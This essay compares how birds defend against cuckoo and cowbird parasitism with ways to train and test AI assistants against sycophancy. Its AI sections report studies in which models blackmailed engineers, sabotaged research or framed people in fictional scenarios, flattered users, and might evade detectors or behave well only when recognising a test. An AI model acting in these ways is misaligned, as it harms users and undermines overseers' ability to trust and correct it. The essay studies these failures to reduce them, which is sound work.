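In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that learning to recognise chicks could do a warbler more harm than good. Suppose a parent learns what its young look like from its first brood, and from then on rejects any chick that looks different. A cuckoo chick pushes everything else out of the nest, so a parent whose first nest contains a cuckoo sees only the cuckoo. The parent would then make an error called misimprinting, in which it learns the cuckoo's appearance as that of its own young, and it would accept cuckoos and reject its own chicks for the rest of its life.

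A small calculation shows why the losses outweigh the gains. Suppose 100 pairs each breed twice, and cuckoos parasitise 20% of nests.

- Twenty pairs raise a cuckoo first. Sixteen of them then hatch a brood of their own, and reject it.
- Eighty pairs raise their own young first. Sixteen of them then hatch a cuckoo, and reject it.

Misimprinting therefore destroys 16 broods, and correct learning removes 16 cuckoos. But the pairs that remove a cuckoo have already lost their brood to it, and gain only the chance to nest again. If *p* is the share of nests with a cuckoo and *s* is the fraction of a brood that a pair saves by rejecting one, then

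average change in broods raised per later nest = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − 1)

This is negative whenever *s* is less than 1, however common cuckoos are, so a parent that accepts every chick does better than one that learns.

Learning is much safer with eggs than with chicks. Davies explains that a bird with a cuckoo egg in its first clutch usually sees its own eggs too, so it learns to accept both kinds. It will accept later cuckoo eggs, but it won't reject its own. Lotem's argument therefore explains how the same bird can reject foreign eggs yet accept any chick.

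If the argument is right, hosts should also learn to recognise chicks when the parasite grows up beside their own young, since they would again learn both. The evidence is mixed. Young *Vidua* finches, African parasites that share the nest with their host's chicks, closely copy the chicks' mouth patterns, which suggests the hosts discriminate. But *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts* notes that hosts of parasites that leave the host's young in the nest generally don't reject parasitic chicks either.

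Grim objects to the model's assumption that first-time breeders have to learn what to reject. In many host species, birds breeding for the first time already reject foreign eggs, and most studies have found that a female's age makes no difference. Some species reject nearly every foreign egg, so few of their birds can have misimprinted. A host with innate recognition can't misimprint. But most of this evidence concerns eggs, and a bird that recognises eggs innately might still have to learn to recognise chicks. Misimprinting therefore fails as a general explanation, though it may still explain why some hosts raise the parasite.

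### What first-time breeders accept

Experience does matter in at least one host. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* describes an experiment on great reed warblers in Hungary, at a site where cuckoos parasitise about 64% of nests. The researchers put a foreign egg into each of 34 finished but empty nests. They later removed any the birds had kept. When the clutch reached five eggs, they swapped one of the host's own eggs for another foreign egg of the same type.

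The birds ejected 9 of the 34 early eggs and 18 of the 34 late ones. The researchers knew the ages of 19 females. Seven of the eight first-time breeders accepted both eggs, and the other ejected both. The 11 older birds ejected more eggs overall, and four of them accepted the early egg but ejected the late one. No bird did the reverse. Older birds evidently became more discriminating as they laid, perhaps because seeing their new eggs refreshed a standard they had learned in earlier years.

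The comparison included only eight first-time breeders, so the difference needs to be replicated. A study of the same species further north found no effect of age. Older birds may also have seen more cuckoos, which could make them warier without teaching them anything about eggs.

The experiment did not test misimprinting, which would require following the birds into later breeding attempts. One comparison counts against the simplest version of misimprinting, in which the first egg a bird sees in a nest sets its standard. At 24 other nests, the researchers added only the late egg, and the birds ejected it from 13, almost the same proportion as at nests where they had already seen a foreign egg. But this comparison pooled birds of all ages, and many may already have had a standard.

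If young birds accept cuckoo eggs and older birds reject them, a population will always contain both groups, and its rejection rate can stay at an intermediate level indefinitely. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992) suggested such an equilibrium in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*. An intermediate rate therefore does not prove that a defence is still spreading.

Raising one parasite may make a host more accepting of others. Great spotted cuckoos that have left the nest sometimes beg from magpies that did not raise them. In *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults*, the only magpies that fed them were already caring for cuckoos and no young of their own. None of the 21 marked magpies that had failed to raise any chick fed them. The magpies that did may have learned to treat cuckoos as their young, but the samples were small, and these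 birds might have fed any begging cuckoo even if they had never raised one.

### When one defence removes the need for another

A host that rejects cuckoo eggs will rarely meet a cuckoo chick, so it may gain little from recognising one. Grim (2006), in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, concluded that the rarity of parasites was the most likely general reason why hosts don't reject parasitic chicks. He later used the term "rarer enemy effect" for the way a host's own defences against parasitic eggs make parasitic chicks even rarer.

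Suppose cuckoos lay in 100 of 1,000 nests. A pair that rejects a cuckoo chick recovers half a brood on average by nesting again, but pairs that inspect chicks also abandon 2% of their own broods by mistake. If no host rejects eggs, chick rejection saves 50 broods and loses 18, so it would spread. But if hosts already remove 90 of the 100 cuckoo eggs, chick rejection saves only 5 broods and loses about 20, so it is harmful.

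Britton, Planqué and Franks (2007), in *Evolution of defence portfolios in exploiter-victim systems*, named this outcome strategy-blocking, meaning that one defence prevents another from appearing, even though the second would be worthwhile without the first. In models like theirs, host and parasite numbers affect each other. Richer surroundings support more hosts, and more hosts support more cuckoos, but cuckoos can't increase beyond the point at which hosts only just replace themselves. Britton (2009), in *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, found that with parameter values suited to reed warblers, cuckoos never become common enough for chick rejection to beat egg rejection. An earlier model by Planqué, Britton and colleagues (2002), in *The adaptiveness of defence strategies against cuckoo parasitism*, found that hosts with both defences were even less likely to displace egg rejecters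 than hosts that rejected only chicks.

With values suited to superb fairy-wrens, the result reverses, and chick rejection blocks egg rejection. Britton attributes this to the long Australian breeding season and the fairy-wren's shorter hatching time, which give a pair that deserts a cuckoo chick a much better chance of raising another brood that year. The model allows both defences, and Britton expected them to occur together where hosts reproduce quickly relative to their death rate and live in rich surroundings.

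### The hosts that reject chicks

The hosts that reject chicks mostly fit this account. Fairy-wrens, like gerygones, usually accept cuckoo eggs, so cuckoo chicks hatch in both hosts' nests often enough to matter. Grim reports that gerygones can eject eggs that look unlike their own, which suggests that the dark cuckoo eggs evade an existing defence. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner likewise argue in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* that cuckoos began a new stage of the contest by defeating the fairy-wrens' egg defences. According to *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield’s Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens*, the cuckoos have since evolved chicks that mimic the host's.

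The calculation that shows learning to be harmful also doesn't apply to gerygones, because they can remove a cuckoo before it destroys their brood. Then *s* is close to 1, and they lose almost nothing on average by learning. In the filmed nests, the cuckoos hatched shortly after the host's chicks, so the parents could have seen their own young first. Grim thinks that learning in so short a time is unlikely, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

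Fairy-wrens are harder to reconcile with Lotem's model, because they often reject the cuckoo chick after it has destroyed the brood. Experienced females are more likely than first-time breeders both to abandon a lone cuckoo chick and to keep a lone chick of their own. They combine what they have learned with other cues, such as whether adult cuckoos are nearby. *True recognition of nestlings by hosts selects for mimetic cuckoo chicks* (2018) concludes more generally that chick-rejecting hosts either don't depend on imprinting on their first brood or use other cues.

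The rarer-enemy argument fits the reed warbler less well than the models suggest. Davies reports that reed warblers accepted 81% of real cuckoo eggs, because the eggs closely match their own. If that held across Britain, where cuckoos parasitised about 6% of reed warbler nests, egg rejection would have lowered the share with a cuckoo chick only to about 5%. Cuckoo chicks were rare in these nests mainly because cuckoos were rare. The dunnock is a clearer exception because it rejects no eggs, and so has no egg defence that could be blocking a chick defence.

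### Too little time, or too much to lose?

Biologists have two general explanations for why a host accepts a parasite. The first, evolutionary lag, is that the host would do better to reject the parasite but hasn't yet evolved the defence. The necessary genetic variation may be missing, or parasitism may be so infrequent that selection works slowly. The second, equilibrium, is that the host would lose more by rejecting than it would save, so acceptance can persist indefinitely.

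The best evidence for evolutionary lag comes from hosts of the brown-headed cowbird. Over the past two centuries, people cleared North American forests for farming, and the cowbird spread into contact with many new hosts. Davies describes an analysis by Hosoi and Rothstein that compared forest species, which are mostly new hosts, with grassland and scrub species that had lived alongside cowbirds for much longer. The old hosts rejected more cowbird eggs, even after the researchers allowed for how many young a parasitised nest loses. Among the old hosts, species that lose fewer young to a cowbird also rejected fewer eggs. The new hosts showed no such relationship, as one would expect if selection had not yet had time to fit their behaviour to their losses.

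A quick rise in egg rejection can come from individual birds changing their behaviour as well as from the host species evolving. When common cuckoos began laying in azure-winged magpies' nests in Japan, the magpies' rejection of eggs rose within a few decades, probably too fast for genetic change. The magpies may already have had the ability to reject foreign eggs. *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* reports that azure-winged magpies rejected 90.3% of foreign eggs in a population where the researchers found no parasitised nests.

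The clearest case for equilibrium is the reed warbler's treatment of well-matched eggs. Davies and colleagues calculated how many of its own eggs a warbler keeps on average under each policy:

| | Nest without a cuckoo egg | Nest with a cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 4 | 0 |
| Reject | 3.6 | 1.75 |

A warbler that tries to reject a cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. In a nest with no cuckoo egg, each such mistake loses the warbler 1.2 eggs on average. In a parasitised nest, the cuckoo has already removed one egg, and the warbler breaks another half an egg on average when it ejects the cuckoo's. If *p* is the share of nests that cuckoos parasitise, rejection is worthwhile only when 1.75*p* > 0.4(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 19%. At the British average of 6%, accepting the egg is better.

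Reed warblers also seem to accept some eggs they could recognise. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* compared a population that rejected many model eggs with one that rejected few. Both were about equally able to recognise the eggs, but they made different decisions about rejecting them.

Accepting the parasite's egg can also be an equilibrium when the egg looks nothing like the host's. Some cowbird hosts have bills too small to remove the parasite's thick-shelled egg, so they can only accept it or desert the nest. If nest sites are scarce and some of their own young would survive beside the cowbird, accepting may be better. National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes “meh”* describes research by Krüger on bulbuls, which fiercely attack nearby adult cuckoos but may do best to accept a cuckoo's egg once it is laid.

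Some hosts may accept foreign eggs because other hosts reject them. In a model by Takasu that Davies discusses, the hosts that suffer most from cowbirds evolve rejection first. Cowbird numbers then fall, and the remaining hosts meet too few cowbirds for rejection to be worthwhile. This would explain why cowbird hosts tend to reject either nearly all foreign eggs or very few. Only 5 of 51 cowbird host species fall in between, compared with 17 of 58 cuckoo host species. But evolutionary lag can explain the same pattern, because heavy parasitism by cowbirds would make rejection spread quickly through a species once it appeared.

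### Parasites that punish rejection

In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that parasites might enforce acceptance by destroying the broods of hosts that reject their eggs, an idea now known as the mafia hypothesis. This can work only if hosts that accept the egg can still raise some of their own young. Suppose a magpie that accepts a great spotted cuckoo's egg raises one chick of its own, while one that rejects it raises four if it escapes punishment and none otherwise. Accepting is then better if the cuckoo punishes more than three-quarters of rejections. That threshold would be higher if magpies could nest again after being punished.

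Davies cites an experiment on magpies by Soler and colleagues (1995) as evidence for retaliation. But another study of magpies in Spain found that rejection of cuckoo eggs increased over nine years as parasitism rose from 40% to 60% of nests. Retaliation could still protect some cuckoo eggs there, but it didn't prevent that increase.

The threat of losing their brood can't explain why hosts of the common cuckoo accept its egg. A reed warbler that accepts the egg loses its whole brood anyway, so it would do better to desert and try again.

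### Which explanation fits which host?

These explanations don't compete for a single answer, because the birds are accepting different things under different conditions.

| Host | What it accepts | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reed warbler | Well-matched cuckoo eggs | Equilibrium, because mistakes lose more than rejection saves when cuckoos are uncommon |
| Reed warbler | Cuckoo chicks | Rarity of cuckoos, perhaps combined with the danger of misimprinting |
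| Great reed warbler, first-time breeders | Foreign eggs | Inexperience, on evidence from few birds |
| Forest hosts of the cowbird | Cowbird eggs | Evolutionary lag |
| Magpie | Some great spotted cuckoo eggs | Retaliation is possible, but doesn't account for changes in rejection |
| Dunnock | Cuckoo eggs unlike its own | Undecided, with lag a plausible candidate |

Davies proposed a genetic test that could help explain cases such as the dunnock's. Common cuckoos belong to strains that each specialise on one host, and a strain that separated recently should differ little from the others genetically. If hosts accept cuckoo eggs because they have not had time to evolve defences, the youngest strains should have the least discriminating hosts and lay eggs that match their hosts' eggs least well.

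## What do host defences suggest for training assistants?

A company that trains an assistant can choose the examples the model learns from, the people who judge its answers and the standard they judge by, whereas a warbler can't choose which eggs it sees first or ask a neighbour to inspect its nest. Each host defence therefore suggests a measure the company could take. But a measure that works in a nest may fail in training, so each needs its own evidence from language models.

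The incentives also differ. Selection favours throwing out a cuckoo's egg because a host that does so usually raises more of its own young, whereas a company that makes its assistant less flattering may lose customers. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward pleasant conversations and continued use, even when the user would be better off using the assistant less.

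### A standard that approval hasn't shaped

Misimprinting happens when a host learns its standard from a nest that already contains the parasite. A reward model trained on past approval can go wrong in a similar way. If its raters liked flattery, it has learned to count that as part of a good answer, so it can't be used to catch flattery. In training, the equivalent of a bird's innate template would be a standard that doesn't come from past approval, such as written principles or an expert's answers.

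Anthropic has tested training on written principles, although not against sycophancy. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put models into fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples:

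| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

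In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, yet they worked as well as the largest set with a small fraction of the data. To make them, Claude invented dilemmas based on sections of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. It then drafted an answer to each and rewrote the answer with the relevant section in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%. That comparison removed the whole step, so it doesn't separate the effect of consulting the constitution from the effect of writing a second draft.

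Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the training examples by the score of Anthropic's preference model. This worked even less well than the method that reached 15%. They believe the preference model judged behaviour in these scenarios poorly because Anthropic's training for good behaviour had been mostly on ordinary chat. If so, this standard learned from preferences failed because it lacked relevant experience, more like a young warbler that has never seen a cuckoo's egg than one that has learned to accept it.

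In other experiments, the researchers trained models on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such documents also improved a smaller model, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

But the reinforcement learning in those experiments rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the principles. Preference training that rewards praise would push against a principle of candour, and the experiments don't show which would have the stronger effect. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods can't replace good rewards, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards that encourage exploitation.

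The experiments also suggest that what a model learns from narrow examples carries over poorly to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. By analogy, training an assistant on examples of correcting chemistry mistakes might do little to improve its answer to a user who asks whether to apologise to a friend.

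### What companies say they want

Companies have begun to give written principles more authority, at least on paper. Anthropic calls Claude's constitution "the final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, and wants all other training to be consistent with it. In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the guidance around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency and acting with care. Supporting human agency means that models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

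The new Spec says the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they didn't foresee. The model should also consider how a user might feel on reflection. If someone is about to send an angry email, for instance, it can point out that they might regret it, but the decision remains theirs.

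These are statements of intent, and there is less evidence about how the models behave. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. OpenAI had earlier reported on its alignment blog how well its models followed a previous version, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. That score covers many kinds of behaviour, so a model could score well and still flatter users.

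Anthropic has published a more specific measurement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. When people asked Claude for personal guidance, it was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two subjects that Anthropic describes as exceptions. These figures show that the constitution had not eliminated sycophancy, but measuring how much it helped would require a comparison with a model trained on different principles.

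Unlike a bird's template, a written standard needs someone to interpret it. When Claude Opus wrote grading criteria for "social harmony", it told the judge to reward answers that avoid correcting the user. A well-meant principle can therefore bring back the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. Hard examples could guard against such readings, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't help a model learn what to do when principles conflict.

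### Keeping sycophancy out of the training data

Host birds can stop a cuckoo from laying in their nest by mobbing it, and then they don't have to recognise its egg. The equivalent in training is to remove sycophantic examples before the model learns from them. Much of the sycophancy in small open models was present before preference training, so a company would have to do this at every stage of training.

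Yang and colleagues recommend such selection but didn't test it. One of their results does suggest that the choice of data matters. SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers under pressure 24.5% of the time after mid-training, an extra stage in which a model trains on a smaller, better collection of text before supervised fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the rate was 53.4%. Better fine-tuning examples might have prevented this increase, but researchers would have to retrain the model without the suspect examples to find out.

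A company could choose which examples to remove using Yang and colleagues' scores, which measure how strongly data activates a model's internal direction for agreement. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. They tended to involve personas, named individuals and cheerful words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring data was drier and more factual. A filter based on these scores might therefore remove many harmless, cheerful examples and keep ones that agree with mistakes in a sober tone.

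The direction also affected some models more than others. When the researchers added it to a model's activity on 20 test prompts, sycophancy rose by 26.5 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3. Subtracting it reduced OLMo 3's sycophancy by 11 points, so the direction was relevant to sycophancy in that model too.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters for preference data and reweighting the comparisons. A company would sort the comparisons by topic, by whether the user's claim is valid and by how open the user seems to disagreement, then give more weight to cases that call for correction. Reweighting works only if raters preferred the correction. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user had made an invalid moral claim, so giving those votes more weight would teach the model to agree more.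 A company with such data would need to recruit new raters for those cases or leave the votes out.

Keeping only the comparisons where a lot was at stake for the user would strengthen the preference for agreeable answers in Chatbot Arena but nearly remove it in HH-RLHF. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreeable answers grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was. In HH-RLHF, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

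Data selection also can't prevent sycophancy as completely as driving off cuckoos prevents cuckoo eggs, because a model can learn to agree from ordinary conversations in which agreement was right. Selection can make sycophancy rarer in the base policy, which gives later training less to amplify, but it can't eliminate it.

### Raters who didn't write the prompt

A company can also change who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models and assistants become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers to it (author-coupled labelling) than when independent raters do.

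The reasoning concerns shared mistakes. A rater who believes something false will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, and the person who stated the false belief is usually someone who holds it. A stranger may not. Suppose that raters who share a mistake choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and raters who don't share it choose that answer 35% of the time. If *s* is the share of independent raters who hold the same false belief, then

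chance that an independent rater chooses agreement = 0.7*s* + 0.35(1 − *s*)

For a mistake that 20% of people make, independent raters choose agreement 42% of the time, while prompt writers choose it 70% of the time. Training would therefore reward agreement if it used the writers' choices, but correction if it used the raters' choices. For a mistake that 80% of people make, independent raters choose agreement 63% of the time, so using them instead of the writers hardly helps. If shared mistakes are the main reason raters favour agreement, the two kinds of labelling should differ most on unusual beliefs. If raters instead favour agreement because it seems kind, how common the mistake is should matter less.

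Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture. The existing preference datasets can't settle it because they give conflicting evidence and differ in too many other respects.

Independent raters also know less about what the user needs. A rater can spot a chemistry error, but only the user knows whether advice about her sister fits the facts. A company might use independent raters to check facts and judge whether praise is deserved, and ask users whether the answer addressed their problem. Hosts can't divide the work this way. Reed warblers warn each other about cuckoos, but each pair has to judge its own eggs.

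### A penalty for agreement

A host bird can still reject a cuckoo's egg after it has been laid. Shapira and colleagues derive a comparable defence for training, a penalty on answers that agree with a user's false belief. The penalty is designed to be the smallest change to ordinary preference training that stops training from increasing such agreement.

Preference training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, exp(β × reward). If the company subtracts a penalty λ (lambda) from the reward of every agreeing answer, each of those weights shrinks by the same factor, exp(−βλ), and the corrections keep their weights. As before, let *p* be the share of base answers that agree, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the average weights of agreeing answers and corrections before the penalty. Then

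change in the share that agrees = *p*(1 − *p*)(exp(−βλ) × *m*₁ − *m*₀) ÷ Z

Here Z is the new average weight. The change is zero when exp(−βλ) × *m*₁ equals *m*₀, and solving for the penalty gives

λ = (1 ÷ β) × log(*m*₁ ÷ *m*₀)

If *m*₁ is no greater than *m*₀, training won't increase agreement and the penalty is zero.

Shapira and colleagues prove that an equal deduction from every agreeing answer stays closer to the ordinary result than any other way of holding agreement at its base level. The KL divergence between two sets of answers has one part that depends on how much agreement each contains and another that depends on the mix within the agreeing answers and within the corrections. The constraint limits only the amount of agreement, so the closest solution changes that amount and leaves both mixes alone. An equal deduction does this, so a clear agreeing answer keeps its advantage over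 a muddled one.

If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections have another, the right penalty is the difference between the two scores. When scores vary within the groups, the average difference can be the wrong penalty. In the earlier example, half of the answers agreed and scored 1, while 95% of the corrections scored 0 and 5% scored 3. The average difference is 0.85, but at β = 1, *m*₁ is 2.72 and *m*₀ is 1.95, so a penalty of 0.33 is enough to hold agreement at 50%. At β = 2 no penalty is needed, because the few excellent corrections outweigh the agreeing answers. The right penalty therefore depends on the optimization pressure as well as on the raters.

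Holding agreement at its base level is a modest aim if the base policy is already sycophantic. To bring the share down to a target *q*, a company would need to add

(1 ÷ β) × (log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) − log(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)))

to the penalty. In the same example at β = 1, cutting agreement from 50% to 10% takes a total penalty of about 2.5, more than seven times the original 0.33. Such a large deduction leaves agreement only where it scores far better than the alternatives, so mistakes in applying it matter more.

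Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty on a model. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It is still unknown whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

The penalty also requires a detector that can tell whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier or a measurement of the model's internal activity. All of these will make mistakes, because users often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and an answer can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. Suppose that 20% of base answers agree with a mistake and score 0.5 higher than the corrections, and that the detector misses 30% of the agreeing answers at random.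 The table shows how many answers agree after training.

| | β = 2 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 40% | 83% |
| Penalty of 0.5, perfect detector | 20% | 20% |
| Penalty of 0.5, detector misses 30% | 27% | 63% |

The imperfect detector prevents most of the increase under weak pressure but only about a third of it under strong pressure. Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it.

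The comparison with egg rejection is loose, because an egg belongs either to the host or to a cuckoo, while an assistant's agreement with a user comes in degrees. Whether that agreement is deserved also depends on facts outside the answer, so "Yes, that's right" may be a good reply to one user and sycophantic to another.

### Judging by what happens later

Some hosts may abandon a chick when it needs care for too long, even if they never notice that it looks wrong. Training could similarly reward an answer for what happens after the conversation instead of how it looked at the time. This wouldn't require detecting flattery, and more tactful flattery wouldn't increase the reward unless it also improved the outcome.

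Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained in this way. They suggest measuring whether users later regret what they did, make progress toward their goals or see their situation more clearly. *Position* argues for this approach but does not test it, and it concedes that the outcomes are hard to observe and to turn into a training signal.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each. If a more agreeable manner raises people's immediate ratings by half a standard deviation, the researcher needs about 64 people per group to detect it. Detecting a change of a twentieth of a standard deviation in how they are doing a month later would take about 6,400 per group.

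It is also hard to tell which answers deserve the credit. If someone has 20 conversations in a month, gets ten replies in each, and then fills in one questionnaire, that single score has to serve as feedback on all 200 replies, and it also reflects everything else that happened to the person that month. Most training rewards a model for each answer. The model would learn little from a signal this weak unless the company collected an enormous number of questionnaires.

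A simpler option is to ask users for the same approval later. This would reduce the advantage of warmth, since its appeal fades over weeks, but it might not reduce the advantage of agreeing with the user. If an assistant talks someone out of apologising to a friend, he may still be pleased with the advice a month later, because he never finds out how the friend would have responded. Asking whether he and the friend are on speaking terms would be more informative. It would also count some of the harm to the friend, and Anderson and colleagues want training to consider effects on people outside the conversation.

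The choice of outcome matters as much as the delay. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, wellbeing questionnaires showed no difference between users of warm and cold models after a month, so a reward based on them would have neither encouraged nor discouraged warmth. The easiest delayed outcome for a company to measure is whether people come back. Meta users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot, so a reward for retention could encourage the same cheerful manner as a reward for hearts.

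Success is clear for a bird, whose own young either survive or don't, but it is harder to define for advice to people. They disagree about whether a marriage that lasted or one that ended was the better result, and someone has to decide before training can reward either. In both cases, a late signal may come after the harm is done. A warbler that abandons a cuckoo chick has already lost its brood, and a company that waits for outcomes may learn that a model gave bad advice only after many users have followed it.

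### The harm of correcting too much

A host that rejects eggs too readily throws out its own. An assistant trained hard against sycophancy could likewise contradict users who are right, withhold praise they have earned, or refuse to admit a mistake. Yang and colleagues explain that the sycophancy test SycEval distinguishes between cases where a user's objection moves a model from a correct answer to a wrong one and cases where it does the reverse. Training that simply teaches a model to stand firm would reduce both kinds of change.

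The share of penalties that fall on deserved agreement depends on how often users are wrong, just as the value of rejecting an odd egg depends on how common cuckoos are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automated grader for undeserved agreement matched the human verdict on about 92% of 299 examples. Suppose that a detector misses 8% of undeserved agreement and wrongly flags 8% of deserved agreement. If 100 of 1,000 agreeing answers endorse a false claim, the detector flags 92 of them, along with 72 of the 900 answers that endorse a sound claim. About 44% of the penalties then fall on deserved agreement. If half of the claims were false, the figure would be 8%.

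Penalising the flagged answers could still be worthwhile in the first case if a needless contradiction does less than about 1.3 times the harm of undeserved agreement. Agreeing with a mistake is probably much worse than needlessly contradicting the user when the question is about a drug dose, but a needless contradiction may be worse when a grieving user says that she did all she could.

A measure that counts only sycophancy won't detect needless challenges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate error, "inappropriate pushback", and leave it out of their score for undeserved agreement. A model that contradicted everyone would therefore get a perfect score. A company that used the score as a reward would also need to penalise needless challenges.

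Training can also go too far by making an assistant cold. Anderson and colleagues recount that users complained in 2025 when ChatGPT was too affirming, and again when it became cold. They point to reports of users mourning GPT-4o after OpenAI introduced GPT-5. These complaints show that some users missed the old manner, but not how many did or whether the new model served them worse. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the coldest version also left some people feeling more negative toward it.

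Mowshowitz has a similar concern about the 2026 Model Spec, in which OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, including passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. He considers this a mistake because he regards these as values rather than style. Reducing sycophancy doesn't require giving up warmth, however. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, the harm came from what a reply endorsed, whether or not its tone was friendly. An assistant could tell the user with the poem that it was glad to read it and that the rhyme in the last line is forced.

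An assistant can also overrule users in the name of their deeper interests. The Spec passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, and Anderson and colleagues note that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. They propose letting users choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. This respects people's choices, but it protects only those who choose to be challenged. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three unlabelled versions of an assistant, more than half preferred to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

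## What do host defences suggest for testing assistants?

A company that has retrained its assistant to flatter users less could check whether the training worked by running a published sycophancy test before and after. But a better score might only mean that the assistant has learned to respond in a way that suits the test. Similarly, a cuckoo's egg can match the typical egg of a host species, but drongos can still reject it because each female's eggs have their own signature.

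### Tests that no single style can pass

A model can do well on a known sycophancy test and still treat users badly. *ELEPHANT* penalises validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-5.6-Luna to show no sympathy, give orders instead of suggestions and challenge the user's premise wherever possible, and gave it 200 of *ELEPHANT*'s prompts. *ELEPHANT*'s scorers flagged only 2.5% of the replies for validation, none for indirectness and 19% for framing. But 56.5% of the replies failed the researchers' own check on whether an assistant acknowledges what the user has told it. In one prompt, the user's prospective father-in-law had died suddenly, and the user had then come across emails that suggested an affair. The reply ordered the user to stop reading private correspondence and ignored the family's grief.

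The experiment shows that a company using *ELEPHANT*'s scores as a reward could get a model that writes this way. This model did so because the researchers told it to, so it isn't evidence that any company has trained one.

A fixed style is much less useful when some cases call for the opposite behaviour. *FIGS* consists of 500 scenarios in which a language model plays the user for five messages and adapts them to the assistant's replies. In some, the user insists without offering new evidence, and the assistant should hold its position. In others, the user produces good evidence, and the assistant should change its mind. An assistant that always stands firm or always gives in will therefore fail one kind of scenario. None of the eight recent models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested failed by refusing to update, but a model trained hard against giving in might.

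The conversations also need to be long enough for failures to appear. In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the assistant's first reply, so a test of single replies would have missed nearly all of them. *SPINE* (2026) describes a test that runs for up to 25 turns and bases each challenge on the model's previous reply.

Small differences in wording can change a test's result. SycEval reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that SycEval's milder objections named an alternative answer only when they came first. In their own experiments with small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that adopted it by 14 to 50 percentage points. When early and late objections both named an alternative, models gave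 in less to the early ones in three of five comparisons. Yao and colleagues likewise found that a named alternative has more effect after a model has committed to an answer.

Gupta and colleagues also moved an instruction about answer format from the objection to the question. One model then gave in 19 points more often and another 8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. A gap between two assistants on a single script may therefore come from the script, so testers should try several wordings of each case.

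Varied tests offer less protection once developers can train on them. Pulipaka and colleagues have published their scenarios and their AI judge, and they ask developers not to use the test for training. Even a developer who respects this request could accidentally collect the scenarios with other text from the web. A company or an outside auditor would therefore need to keep some scenarios private and replace them regularly. Outsiders can't check a private test, but the auditor could publish each set after retiring it. Some scenarios should also look like ordinary use, because a model that has learned to follow its grader might behave well only when it recognises a test.

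### Separate scores for separate cues

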